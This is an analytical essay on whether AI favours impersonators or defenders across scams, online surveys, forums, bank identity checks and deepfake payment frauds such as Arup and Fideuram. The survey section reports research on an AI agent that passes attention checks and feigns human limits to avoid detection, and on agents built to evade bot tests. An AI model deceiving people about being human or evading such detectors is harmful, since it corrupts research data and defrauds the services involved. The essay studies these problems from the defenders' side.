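AI gives both sides more capacity, as a larger budget would. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) model invasions and software attacks in which both sides invest more. In these models, the added investment helps attackers at first and defenders later.

Their software model shows why. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and the attacker and defender each find some at random. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only flaws that the defender missed.

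| Flaws found by each side | Flaws the attacker can use, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 |

As AI helps both sides find more flaws, the attacker benefits at first because the two sides mostly find different ones. Eventually, the defender finds so many that few are left for the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe also find that defenders do better if the two sides tend to find the same flaws, which could happen if both use similar AI tools.

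Parts of identity verification fit this model. Attackers have a limited number of ways to replace the camera's signal in a bank's app, and a company has a limited number of procedures for recovering a lost account. AI could help defenders find and fix nearly all the weaknesses in the app and the procedures. But the model doesn't account for new flaws, which every new app version or phone can add. Defenders win in the long run only if they fix flaws faster than new ones appear.

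Judging faces and voices fits less well with the four conditions that, according to Garfinkel and Dafoe, together give defenders the eventual advantage. First, a defender who fully covers one point can stop nearly every attack there. Second, with enough investment, the defender can cover every point. Third, at lower levels of investment, gaps remain for the attacker to exploit. Fourth, the attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and does some damage if it succeeds at any point. Judging by appearance fails the first condition if fakes are good enough, because a bank can inspect every session as carefully as possible and still accept some fakes.

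Their model of missile attacks on a ship is a better comparison. Each defensive missile has some chance of missing, so doubling the missiles on both sides doubles the expected number of hits on the ship. Similarly, if a check misses 2.8% of attacks, 1,000 attempts produce 28 accepted fakes and 10,000 produce 280, even though the defender has paid for ten times as many checks. The proportion would change only if the check improved or attacks stopped being profitable.

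Garfinkel and Dafoe leave phishing and other attacks that deceive people to future research, so applying their model to scams is speculative. A scammer can contact anyone who has a phone, and defenders can't watch every private conversation. But most of the stolen money has to pass through a much smaller number of banks and cryptocurrency exchanges. AI may therefore help defenders more if they use it to examine payments rather than conversations.

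### Cheaper conversation and more victims

A long scam used to require a lot of labor for each victim, and much of that labor went to people who never paid. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, treats this as the scammer's own problem with false positives. If C is the cost of approaching someone and G is the net gain from a person who pays, approaching everyone is profitable only if the share who would pay is greater than

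**C / (G + C)**

Suppose a romance scam takes 20 conversations over two months, each as long as the 200-message chat priced earlier. A worker who earns $5 an hour and spends two hours on each conversation costs $200. At the late-2024 price of $1.21 per conversation, a model costs about $24 for all 20 if it keeps only a short summary of the earlier ones. If each successful scam brings in $5,000, the scammer breaks even when one target in 25 pays with human labor, or about one in 208 with the model.

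Scammers start with the most promising targets and stop when the next one isn't worth the cost. In an example from Herley, a scammer can tell a likely victim from an unlikely one 90% of the time. If the cost is so high that approaching even the most promising 0.1% of people would lose money, the scammer reaches only about 0.2% of potential victims. Under conditions about ten times more favorable, the share is about 5%. Cutting the cost per target tenfold has nearly the same effect, so it could multiply the number of victims by about 27. These figures are based on an assumed bell-shaped distribution, not data, but they show that the number of victims can rise much faster than costs fall.

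Herley's argument also explains why scam emails told such far-fetched stories. An implausible email puts off skeptical people before they waste the scammer's time. If replying costs almost nothing, a scammer can use a more believable opening and keep talking to people who have doubts.

This is probably the best argument that AI agents favor impersonators, though the evidence for full automation is still thin. The Turing-test experiments described earlier lasted only minutes. In a two-month scam, an agent also has to remember what it promised, avoid account bans and handle the payment. Scammers could automate the slow middle of a scam first and leave the request for money to a person. They would keep most of the savings even if that person spent two hours on each of the few targets who got that far.

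### Fraud has to pay

Cheaper fraud attempts don't create new ways to collect money. According to Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, a network of hijacked computers sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 but apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million. Fraud has to be profitable on average to support a criminal business, so a demonstration in which one deepfake fools one bank is weak evidence that the method could support one.

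*Phishing and Money Mules* concludes that the bottleneck in exploiting stolen bank accounts appears to be recruiting money mules rather than stealing credentials. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, point out that US rules protect customers whose bank passwords are stolen, so when the bank reverses the transfer to the mule, the mule loses the money.

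If a gang has 50 mules and each can handle two transfers, it can empty only 100 accounts. AI that gives the gang access to 1,000 accounts instead of 100 won't increase the number of thefts, but it will let the gang choose the 100 richest, so losses can still rise.

The bottleneck is weaker when victims send the money themselves. Someone who believes in a fake investment may buy cryptocurrency and transfer it directly to the scammer, and no bank can reverse that transfer. This was rare when Florêncio and Herley were writing, but complaints involving cryptocurrency accounted for more than half of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025. Their argument still applies well to impersonators who open or take over bank accounts, but much less to long scams, where AI also saves the most labor.

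### When the person is real

An impersonator who can't get a fake accepted can pay a real person to open an account, rent an existing one, or trick an account's owner into making a payment. In all of these cases the face check works as intended, because the customer is alive, present and the true owner of the passport. Since the face is genuine, TV for the face is zero, and better deepfake detection won't help.

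This limits how much deterrence a bank can get from a stricter check. Suppose a fake costs $29 per attempt, and recruiting a real person to open an account costs $1,000.

| Share of fakes accepted | Cost per successful fake | Cheapest way to get an account |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $580 | Fake, $580 |
| 2.9% | $1,000 | Either, $1,000 |
| 0.5% | $5,800 | Real person, $1,000 |

Below 2.9%, a stricter check no longer raises the cost of an account, but it may still reject more honest customers. The bank would do better to spend the money on spotting unusual payments after the account opens.

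Displacement is still a partial success for defenders. Unlike software, a recruited person can change their mind, keep the money or talk to the police, and can't open a thousand accounts at one bank under their own name. But AI can also lower the cost of recruitment, for example by running fake job interviews that end with a request to open an account. Some recruits won't know they are helping a criminal, and they may lose their own money when the bank reverses the transfers.

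In Britain, losses to unauthorised fraud fell by £81 million between 2020 and 2025, while losses to authorised fraud, where criminals trick the victim into paying, rose by £155 million. These changes are consistent with criminals moving from unauthorised to authorised fraud, but they don't show that the same criminals switched methods or that AI was the reason.

More recent research by Socure, which sells identity checks and fraud detection, suggests that AI is expanding consumer fraud (Singal, *AI may be creating new fraudsters, not just enabling existing ones*, October 2026). Offenders are targeting more businesses and using genuine identities to get past traditional checks. If Socure is right, defenders face more offenders as well as better-equipped ones.

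Like the other vendors, Socure has a commercial interest in this conclusion. It is also hard to show that AI caused someone to commit fraud for the first time. A stronger study would compare how often people with and without access to a particular tool started committing fraud, after accounting for other differences between them. The use of genuine identities is easier to believe, because it fits the British figures and the general finding that impersonators choose the cheapest method that works.

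### Evidence that would settle the question

The following measurements would help show whether impersonators or defenders are gaining, which claims about more realistic fakes or more detections won't do. They would be especially useful if the same organization repeated them every few months.

| Measurement | Impersonators are gaining if | Defenders are gaining if |
|---|---|---|
| Errors of newly retrained detectors on generators released afterwards | Errors rise with each generation, even after retraining | Errors stay low, or retraining quickly corrects them |
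| Accepted fakes per 10,000 genuine customers, from in-person rechecks | The number rises at the same false-rejection rate | The number falls at the same false-rejection rate |
| Posts a fake account makes before removal | The number rises | The number falls without more mistaken bans |
| Number of long-scam victims and size of their losses | Scammers reach many more people, including those with little to steal | Victims become fewer and total losses fall |
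| Price of a rented or recruited real account | The price falls | The price rises |

The first measurement is the best test of whether detectors are approaching the mathematical limit. A detector that fails on a new generator's output but succeeds after retraining on it was only out of date. If several independent teams retrained their detectors on that output and still got an AUC of only about 0.7, there would probably be few clues left in the fakes' appearance for detectors to find.

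The long-scam row tests the effect of AI agents. If agents have made conversation much cheaper, scammers should start pursuing people who used to be too poor or too skeptical to be worth the effort. The average loss per victim could then fall while the number of victims and total losses rise.

If accepted fakes become rare and real accounts become more expensive to rent, defenders are making fraud harder overall. But if rented accounts stay cheap and plentiful as fakes become rare, fraudsters have only changed methods.

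## Can surveys, forums and other services open to anyone survive?

Many open services can survive, but usually only by giving new accounts fewer privileges than old ones. Survey panels, forums and review pages need many different people but rarely need their names. Fake accounts do the most damage where a new account can immediately earn money or count as a vote.

### A survey respondent for five cents

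Online survey companies pay people a dollar or two to answer questions for researchers, advertisers and pollsters. A fake respondent can earn that payment or shift the result.

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood described a program that completes surveys by itself. One part reads each page, converts any pictures and video into text, and enters the answers with human-like pauses, mouse movements and typing errors. The other part, OpenAI's language model o4-mini, chooses the answers. Westwood gave it an invented age, income, education and state, a memory of its earlier answers and about 500 words of general instructions. Answering as an 88-year-old, the program reported having children but spending no time at their sports events, because the children were grown up.

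Survey companies use attention checks, such as an instruction to pick a particular answer, to catch careless people and simple bots. Westwood tried 20 of these on the program, using 300 personas for each check, and it failed ten of the 6,000 trials. It also hid abilities that few people have, declining 98% of requests for things like a passage of the US Constitution from memory.

A typical survey cost about 5 cents to complete and paid $1.50, leaving a profit of $1.45.

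However, Westwood skipped the simulated mouse and keyboard in most trials to save time, so the 99.8% is evidence that the answers looked human, but not that the typing did. He also didn't test whether the program could open an account with a survey company and keep it.

### How few fakes could change a poll

Westwood also examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which averaged 1,599 respondents each. Between 10 and 52 fake respondents per poll would have changed which candidate was ahead. The number is small because the race was close, and a one-point lead among 1,600 people is 16 people.

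Chance could also have reversed such a lead, since in a poll of this size the sampling error on the gap between two candidates is about five points either way. Moving the result beyond a poll's margin of error would have taken 55 to 97 fake responses. Westwood says the risk is greater for issues that few polls cover, because no other results would contradict a manipulated one.

One sentence of instructions was enough to bias the program. Without it, the program named China as America's main military rival 86% of the time. That fell to 12% when Westwood told it never to give answers that were negative toward China.

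The fakes would also have to get into the poll. If a panel has 100,000 members and invites 1,600 at random, an impersonator needs about 1,000 fake members to get 16 into the sample. At the earlier bulk estimate of $3 per chatting persona, that would cost $3,000. If the panel checked documents and selfies, and each accepted fake cost $580 as in the earlier bank example, the total would be $580,000. A poll that recruits anyone who clicks on an advertisement has neither random selection nor identity checks to protect it.

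### The panels' replies

Andrew Gordon argues in *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution* that completing one survey is much easier than deceiving a platform for months. He works for Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants for researchers. Prolific allows one account per person, tracks devices and behavior across surveys, and limits how much work each participant gets.

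The arithmetic supports him on fraud for profit. If each accepted fake costs $580, an impersonator would need to complete 400 surveys that pay $1.45 each to break even. A $1.50 identity check adds only 1.5 cents to the cost of each survey if an honest participant completes 100 of them.

Verasight, another panel company, describes similar defenses in *Solving the "existential threat of large language models to online survey research"* (2025). It requires a US mobile number from a paid carrier, compares members' details with public records and limits how many surveys they take.

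In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) complain that Westwood withheld the code needed to test his claims and failed to distinguish people who get help from a chatbot from programs that work alone. PNAS, which published his study, rejected their letter. One of the letter's authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction between assisted people and programs matters, because a panel can verify a person perfectly and still receive a chatbot's answers.

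### What the 2026 counts found

Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a study funded by Prolific. Gordon and colleagues flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not human, compared with about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. In an earlier test, their detector had correctly classified 125 AI responses and 124 human ones. Westwood objected that outsiders can't check these results because Prolific hasn't given them access to the detector.

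In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (October 2026), Zhang, Walatka and colleagues tried a larger set of AI detection tests, 12 in all, on 211 people who took the survey in person and on several AI agents. Five tests caught many agents and wrongly flagged very few people. The best flagged answers that were typed too fast or too evenly, or were mostly pasted. Another hid instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read.

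| Source of respondents | Number | Failed the typing test | Failed at least one of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% |

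These failure rates are not exact counts of AI agents, because someone at home may paste an answer from a chatbot or look up a fact, which the people tested in person couldn't easily do. The samples are also small, so Prolific's true failure rate could be from about 3% to 10%. But the choice of platform clearly matters a lot. Amazon permanently closed Mechanical Turk on September 30, 2026, and its notice, *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026), gives no reason.

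Zhang and colleagues also asked outside experts to build agents that would escape detection. Six who didn't know the tests all failed. One who knew all five tests and could practice on the survey succeeded, but didn't try to beat one of the tests, Google's reCAPTCHA. This expert's agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 for every $1 it earned.

Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, find this protection unconvincing because agents keep getting cheaper. The agent would break even if its cost fell by 84%, and the price of a comparable text conversation fell by more than that in under two years. Survey designers can change the tests, which would force fraudsters to pay for new development. But the price already offers no protection against someone who wants to sway a poll, since fifty responses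 at $6.23 each cost $312.

Chatbot help is a separate problem, and the best measurement suggests that it is uncommon. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with their survey records. ChatGPT had supplied or shaped an answer in 1% of 712,930 submissions, with no detectable rise from December 2022 to February 2026. Five percent of the workers accounted for 64% of these cases.

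The true rate could be higher, since most of these workers also used other AI services that the researchers couldn't see. The rate can also be much higher than average on particular tasks. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a Prolific pilot in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question, though this doesn't prove that they used AI.

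Workers risk little by using AI. Researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found, including all 60 where the instructions clearly banned AI.

### When asking for a name makes the data worse

A pollster could ask respondents for their names and addresses and keep only those who match a voter record. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested this for the Pew Research Center with 11,114 people who had volunteered for an online survey in November 2024. About half agreed to give their details, and only 36% of the full sample matched a voter record, so the method discarded almost two-thirds of the responses.

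Most of the discarded responses were good. One sign of a bogus respondent is answering "yes" to nearly everything, which 3% of people who refused to give their details did, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Some bogus respondents evidently gave details, perhaps someone else's, that matched a real voter.

Simple trap questions worked better. Mercer asked about impossible or extremely unlikely experiences, and 10% of respondents claimed to have visited the International Space Station. Removing everyone who fell for at least one of four traps cut the share of habitual "yes" answers from 7% to 1%. These traps catch careless people but not capable AI. Westwood's program did not claim an impossible experience in any trial.

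People commit much survey fraud without AI. Researcher Leib Litman found people trading Mechanical Turk accounts on Facebook and concluded that many apparent bots were people abroad with poor English, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. Pollsters can also fake a poll without any respondents. In August 2026, a polling firm admitted inventing results for two prominent races, Axios journalist Neal Rothschild reported in *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026).

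Open services can adapt most reliably by choosing their participants instead of accepting volunteers. Mercer says polls that recruit participants offline by random sampling are generally immune to bogus respondents. An impersonator can't join such a poll without intercepting an invitation, but the pollster has to contact many people who never reply.

Small studies that share an open link are the most vulnerable. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey whose organizers expected about 60 people to respond. It received 32 responses in the first three weeks, but the total jumped to 2,334 in the fourth. The researchers suspected that AI had written most of the responses.

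### Forums and social platforms

A fake forum account can advertise a product, spread an opinion or vote for other fakes. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) estimates that 40 cents of bought votes can lift a planted post on Reddit, a large discussion site, high enough that chatbots tend to quote it. The estimate is for 20 votes at an advertised price of 2 cents each and assumes that Reddit doesn't remove them. It excludes the cost of the account that writes the post.

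In March 2026, Reddit announced that it would label permitted bots, keep removing spam, make suspicious accounts easier to report and ask some accounts to show that a human runs them (PPC Land, 2026; Business Standard, 2026). Only accounts that already look suspicious will get these checks, so most users will never see one. Reddit still allows people to post AI-written text, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*.

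Reddit's preferred check is a passkey, a sign-in key that a person unlocks on their own device, usually with a fingerprint, face or PIN. It costs the site almost nothing and doesn't reveal the person's name. But Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, acknowledged that it shows only that "a human probably did something," Biometric Update reports. A worker earning $5 an hour who takes ten seconds to unlock each passkey could verify many accounts for 1.4 cents each.

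Huffman also mentioned World ID, which could show that each account belongs to a different person. That would make vote buying more expensive, but Reddit hasn't required it for everyone. PYMNTS's *Reddit Wants Users to Prove They Are Human* reports that communities that depend on pseudonyms have resisted compulsory identity checks.

For now, Reddit depends mainly on deletion. It removes an average of 100,000 bot and spam accounts a day, often before anyone sees their posts. If each replacement needs only a 3-cent email address, replacing them all costs spammers $3,000 a day. Deletion therefore works mostly by preventing the accounts from earning anything. The number of accounts removed doesn't show how many fakes remain.

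In October 2026, Reddit said it planned to make logging in the norm. In the second quarter, 77.7 million of its 130.3 million daily visitors were logged out (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit plans to make logins the norm after 20 years*). The reported reason for the change is lost traffic from Google, not fake users (Velasco, 2026, *Reddit Will Force Users To Log In As Google AI Cannibalizes Search*). A login requirement would inconvenience millions of honest readers but hardly affect an impersonator who already has accounts.

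Digg, a smaller rival that had recently relaunched, shut down its app in early 2026 and blamed bots it couldn't control, TechSpot reports. A new site has few trusted members and little past behavior to compare new accounts with, so fakes can outnumber real users before the site can detect them.

### Reviews, public comments and music

A marketplace can accept reviews only from accounts that bought the product, which costs honest reviewers nothing extra. A seller can still buy their own product through fake customers, but they get most of the money back. On a $20 item, the seller might lose $3 in commission and $5 in postage, or $8 per review.

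Suppose a product has 100 reviews that average four stars. Raising the average to 4.5 takes 100 five-star reviews and costs $800. If the product had only ten reviews, the same increase would take ten more and cost $80. A purchase requirement therefore protects established products much better than new ones. A marketplace could also look for sets of reviews that are too similar, since Tchernichovski and Jacoby note that AI agents' output varies much less than people's.

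When submitting a public comment to a government costs almost nothing, fake comments can outnumber real ones. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments a US regulator received in 2017 about internet rules were fake. A single college student submitted 7.7 million of them. This happened before cheap generative AI, and many of the comments repeated the same text, which made them easier to group. At the late-2024 price of $3 per million tokens, writing 18 million different comments of 300 tokens each would cost about $16,000.

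US agencies can survive fake comments because they don't have to count comments as votes. They must consider the substance, so a million copies of an argument should carry no more weight than one. But somebody still has to find the arguments, and reading 22 million comments at ten seconds each would take one person about 30 working years. Agencies can use software to group the comments, but it may overlook an unusual one from a real person.

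On music streaming services, both songs and listeners can be fake. Deezer reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. Deezer labels the tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so listeners rarely encounter them, but it still has to process them.

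Fake listening is profitable because many streaming services pay artists according to their share of total plays. Suppose a fraudster uses a $12 monthly subscription to play 30-second clips around the clock, and each play earns 0.3 cents. That would produce 86,400 plays a month, worth $259. Fraudsters can spread these plays over many accounts to make them look normal. If a service instead divided each subscriber's fee among only the artists that subscriber played, a fake account could never earn back more than its $12 fee. This would remove most of the profit without any identity check.

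### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

arXiv is a free website where scientists post papers, usually before a journal has reviewed them. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years to 40,363 in September 2026. On October 1, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month and called this a stopgap in response to AI, in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026). Its moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope."

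Submissions still rose by 4% to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026). The total can rise without anyone cheating, because the limit affects only those who would have submitted more than two papers, and more people may submit one.

The limit works only as long as one person can't pose as several. Someone who wants to post 20 papers a month needs ten submitters. Real co-authors could take turns if arXiv counts only the person who submits, and an impersonator could invent the other nine. A $3 persona that lasted a year could submit 24 papers, at 12.5 cents each. With a personhood credential rented for $30, the cost would be $1.25 per paper, which is still very little for someone whose career depends on publications.

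arXiv has a stronger defense in its endorsement system, under which many new submitters need the support of an established author. An endorser who vouches for ten invented people risks their own reputation. However, the same requirement can delay an honest researcher who has no contacts in the field.

### What each adaptation costs honest people

| Adaptation | How impersonators respond | Cost to honest newcomers | Cost to anonymous speakers |
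|---|---|---|---|
| Small payment | Pay for each account | The fee, which is hardest on poor people | The payment may reveal a name |
| Invitation | Persuade or bribe a member | People without contacts may never get in | The person who invites them may know who they are |
| Reputation built over time | Prepare many accounts in advance | Weeks or months with little influence | A one-time account has no standing |
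| Personhood check | Rent or recruit real people | Some can't or won't complete it | They must trust the issuer |
| Ranking that ignores head counts | Produce content that ranks well | Good work may take longer to be noticed | Usually none |
| Closure to newcomers | Buy an existing account | Complete exclusion | Only current members can speak |

A small fee deters fake accounts only if the service also removes them quickly. Suppose a forum charges $1 per account. If each fake account votes 100 times before it is removed, the fee adds a cent per vote, raising the cost of the 20 votes needed to lift a post from 40 cents to 60. If the forum removes each account after one vote, the fee adds $20 to the cost of those 20 votes.

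Reputation has a similar weakness, because impersonators can create accounts in bulk and let them age. It also disadvantages people who have a good reason to use a new account, such as an employee who wants to report misconduct once and never post again. Years of posts under one pseudonym may also contain enough details to identify the writer.

Personhood checks can change who takes part. Tchernichovski and Jacoby expect that the people most likely to refuse biometric checks will be those with reasons to avoid a registry, such as undocumented workers and political minorities. A survey that loses them may have fewer fake respondents but still represent the population less accurately.

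Users who browse in a private window or hide their location with a VPN already run into registration walls, block pages and repeated CAPTCHAs, according to a Mozilla post that Belshaw quotes in *Anonymous credentials for the web (no, not those kind)*.

Forums can reduce this problem by setting different rules for posting and voting. An anonymous witness needs people to read their post, but doesn't need a vote on which posts appear first. A forum could let unverified accounts post, limit how often they do so, and count votes only from accounts with a personhood credential or a long record. Moderators would still have to deal with fake posts, but an impersonator could no longer push one to the top with 40 cents' worth of votes. A paid survey can't make this distinction, because it pays for every answer it accepts and counts that answer in its results.

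## Can banking, hiring and payment approval stay remote?

Most banking and payment approval can stay remote, because a bank or finance department can usually check a request through a channel the impersonator doesn't control. Hiring is harder to keep remote, because an employer often meets applicants for the first time on a screen, then mails the successful one a laptop. Unlike a forum, these institutions need to know who someone is, and a single mistake can cost them millions.

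### Opening a bank account

How much a thief can make from a fake account depends on what the account can do on its first day. A crypto account lets a thief move money quickly and often irreversibly. Crypto firms had the highest fraud rate of any industry in Entrust's 2026 data, at 5.8%. A new account at an ordinary bank is empty until someone pays into it or the bank lends to its owner.

In one of the first documented cases, a gang used stolen identities and a face-swapping program to apply for online loans, according to *LCQ9*, the Hong Kong government's written reply to a legislator in June 2024. The case involved only HK$200,000 (about $26,000) over less than a year, and police arrested nine people.

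Entrust's data suggest that banks can defend themselves. The fraud rate at traditional banks was 81% lower in 2026 than in 2024, which Entrust credits to sustained investment in checks. Some fraudsters may have moved to digital-first banks, where Entrust detected about eight times as many deepfakes as a year earlier, though that figure counts only detections.

Regulators now accept digital IDs as well as photos of ID cards. According to Entrust, US regulators confirmed in September 2026 that banks can use state-issued mobile driver's licenses to verify customers, including remotely. In the EU, new anti-money-laundering rules recognize electronic identification that meets set security levels, and banks will have to accept the EU's digital identity wallet by December 2027.

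These rules let banks replace selfies, but they aren't evidence that banks have done so. By the earlier estimate, requiring a credential is worthwhile only once about 87% of honest customers have one. Entrust expects wallets and document checks to coexist for years, and the late arrival of EU wallets also suggests they will.

A bank can also limit what a customer can do after passing the weaker check. If it accepts one fake in 20, each fake account costs a thief about $789 under the earlier estimates, including the payout. A thief who could take no more than $500 before the bank noticed would lose money. Honest customers who needed to send more could show a wallet or visit a branch.

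### Getting back into an account

Entrust reports that takeovers of existing accounts made up 52% of bank fraud in 2026 and new accounts the other 48%. It concludes that thieves are turning to established accounts. The split alone can't show this, since the takeover share would also rise if fake new accounts became rarer.

Account recovery is still a concern for both banks and issuers of credentials. Entrust says it is often the weakest identity check a business runs. At a careless bank, a thief may be able to take over an account just by calling, reciting a date of birth and registering a new phone.

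Delaying transfers helps more than a better face check. Suppose a thief spends $29 per attempt, one attempt in 50 succeeds, and a stolen account yields $5,000. Each takeover costs $1,450, so the thief profits. Now suppose the bank blocks large transfers for three days after an account recovery and warns the customer in the meantime. If 80% of the real owners object in time, the average takings fall to $1,000 per takeover, which is less than the thief spent.

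The warning has to go to the customer's old phone number and email address as well as any new ones, because a thief often starts by changing the contact details. This safeguard inconveniences honest people who lose a phone and need to make a large payment that week. A bank with branches can let them prove their identity at a counter, while an app-only bank would need a partner such as a post office.

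### A voice as a password

Some banks let customers identify themselves by voice over the phone. Software turns a recording of the customer into numbers that describe the voice, then compares them with later calls. In February 2023, the Vice journalist Joseph Cox used an AI clone of his own voice to get into his account at Lloyds, a British bank. In July 2025, Sam Altman, whose project World offers an alternative to voice checks, told a Federal Reserve conference that AI had fully defeated them and that it was crazy for institutions to still accept them.

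British banks were still using voice recognition in 2025, and UK Finance partly credited it for that year's fall in telephone banking fraud to £7.9 million. Such a low figure suggests that a $5 voice clone is not enough to empty an account. A thief also needs a recording of a particular customer, their personal details and somewhere to send the money, and the bank may check the caller's number and past behavior.

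A matching voice can still be useful as one clue among several. If a bank's other checks stop 95% of attempted takeovers and the voice check stops half of the rest, the share that succeeds falls from 5% to 2.5%. But a matching voice alone shouldn't be enough to authorize a transfer. The bank can ask the caller to confirm the transfer in an app on a phone they registered earlier, which an impersonator with only a cloned voice can't do.

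### Arup's recorded meeting

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering and design firm, received a message about a secret transaction that appeared to be from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee was suspicious until he joined a video call with what looked like the CFO and several colleagues, Fortune (2024) reports. He made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over a week, according to the South China Morning Post. The transfers totaled HK$200 million ($25.6 million).

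A police superintendent told reporters that everyone on the call except the victim was fake and that the fraudsters had made the videos in advance from public footage (HKFP, 2024), though retellings often describe a live deepfake meeting. The Hong Kong government adds that there was no interaction during the meeting. The fraudsters gave their instructions, ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the remaining payment orders by instant message. Dezeen reports that the employee discovered the fraud after raising the matter with headquarters.

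The impersonators therefore used AI to make a convincing recording and carried out the rest of the deception through ordinary messages. A simple question would probably have exposed the recording in 2024, but an impersonator using a live face swap could now answer it. Hong Kong police advised people to ask callers to turn their heads, but someone using a live face swap can do that too, though often with visible flaws. The police also advised checking by phone, which remains just as useful as fakes improve.

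Hong Kong police received only three reports of deepfake fraud from January to November 2024, according to the Hong Kong government.

### Fideuram's €95 million

Impersonators defrauded Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's Intesa Sanpaolo, in February 2026, and the case became public on September 25. Fideuram's chairman received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Intesa's chief executive, asking for urgent help with a foreign deal. A caller then posed as a senior lawyer and confirmed the request. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) cites two unnamed sources who said the fraudsters had used AI to copy the lawyer's voice. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) reports that the chairman knew the lawyer personally and thought he recognized him.

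These reports attribute only the voice in the deception to AI. Il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026) says the fraudsters didn't need to break into any computer system. Williams's *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (2026), citing a court's seizure order, reports that the WhatsApp message came from a number the chairman didn't know. Emails that seemed to come from the law firm followed, with details of the companies and accounts to pay.

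A second person, Fideuram's head of finance and treasury, was involved in the payments, but the fraudsters had prepared him too. Someone posing as Fideuram's chief executive had messaged him to expect an urgent, confidential request, so when the chairman contacted him, the request seemed to confirm the message.

Fideuram sent 11 payments over three days. The figures in Williams's account show how much the timing mattered.

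| Payments | Sent | Returned or frozen |
|---|---|---|
| February 23–24, to Portuguese companies | €52.6 million | €13.1 million |
| February 25, to an account in Hong Kong | €42.6 million | €42.6 million |

Fideuram recovered all of the money sent on the day the alarm was raised, but investigators froze only a quarter of the earlier payments. The missing €39.5 million, which Reuters puts at €36 million, passed through foreign accounts and cryptocurrency platforms. Williams says a Portuguese bank noticed the fraud first, while Reuters says Fideuram did.

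Milan prosecutors are investigating two more voice-cloning frauds against banks. A manager at one bank authorized about €24 million in payments in May, and a smaller bank lost about €2 million, according to il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l’IA truffate tre banche* (2026). Investigators recovered some of the money in both cases.

Criminals were posing as executives long before they could clone voices. Il Giornale mentions older frauds that cost the Italian companies Sisal and Maire Tecnimont €5.5 million and €18 million, and describes the cloned voice at Fideuram as a step up from these. The voice may well have persuaded the chairman to pay, since he had already noticed the unfamiliar number, but nobody can know whether he would have paid without the call.

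### Why calling back works against a perfect fake

Better deepfake detection would probably not deter fraud on this scale. If a gang spends €50,000 preparing each attempt and a success brings in €36 million, the gang profits on average as long as more than one attempt in 720 succeeds.

In a callback, the employee ignores any phone number in the request and calls the supposed sender on a number the company already had. The real executive answers and says they didn't ask for any money. The fraud succeeds only if the employee believes the fake and the impersonator also controls the known number. If the impersonator controls that number in one attempt out of 1,000, even a perfect fake will fail at least 99.9% of the time.

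The call is also cheap. If it takes five minutes of two people's time at $60 an hour each, it costs $10. A company that checked 1,000 large payments a year would spend $10,000, and would break even if the calls prevented one loss the size of Arup's every 2,500 years.

Requiring two approvers helps only if they rely on different evidence. Suppose a fake deceives each approver 10% of the time. It deceives both 1% of the time if they judge independently, but 10% of the time if the second simply trusts the first. A perfect fake shown to both would deceive both. One approver should therefore call the person who made the request, while the other checks the recipient and the reason for the payment against the company's own records.

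Fideuram's treasury head received a message and a request from his chairman. These looked like two sources, but both came from the same gang. He would have exposed the fraud by calling his chief executive on a known number, however convincing the lawyer's voice was.

Call-backs can fail if a thief has hijacked the executive's phone number through a SIM swap or changed the number in the company directory. A request from a genuine account can also be fraudulent. Forbes Italia's *Fideuram, 95 milioni trasferiti dopo un falso messaggio del ceo Messina* (2026) describes how criminals took over a certified email account at Italy's Interior Ministry and emailed Revolut, a digital bank, to request customer files, obtaining about 700. Replying to the email would have reached the criminals, but calling the ministry's switchboard probably wouldn't have.

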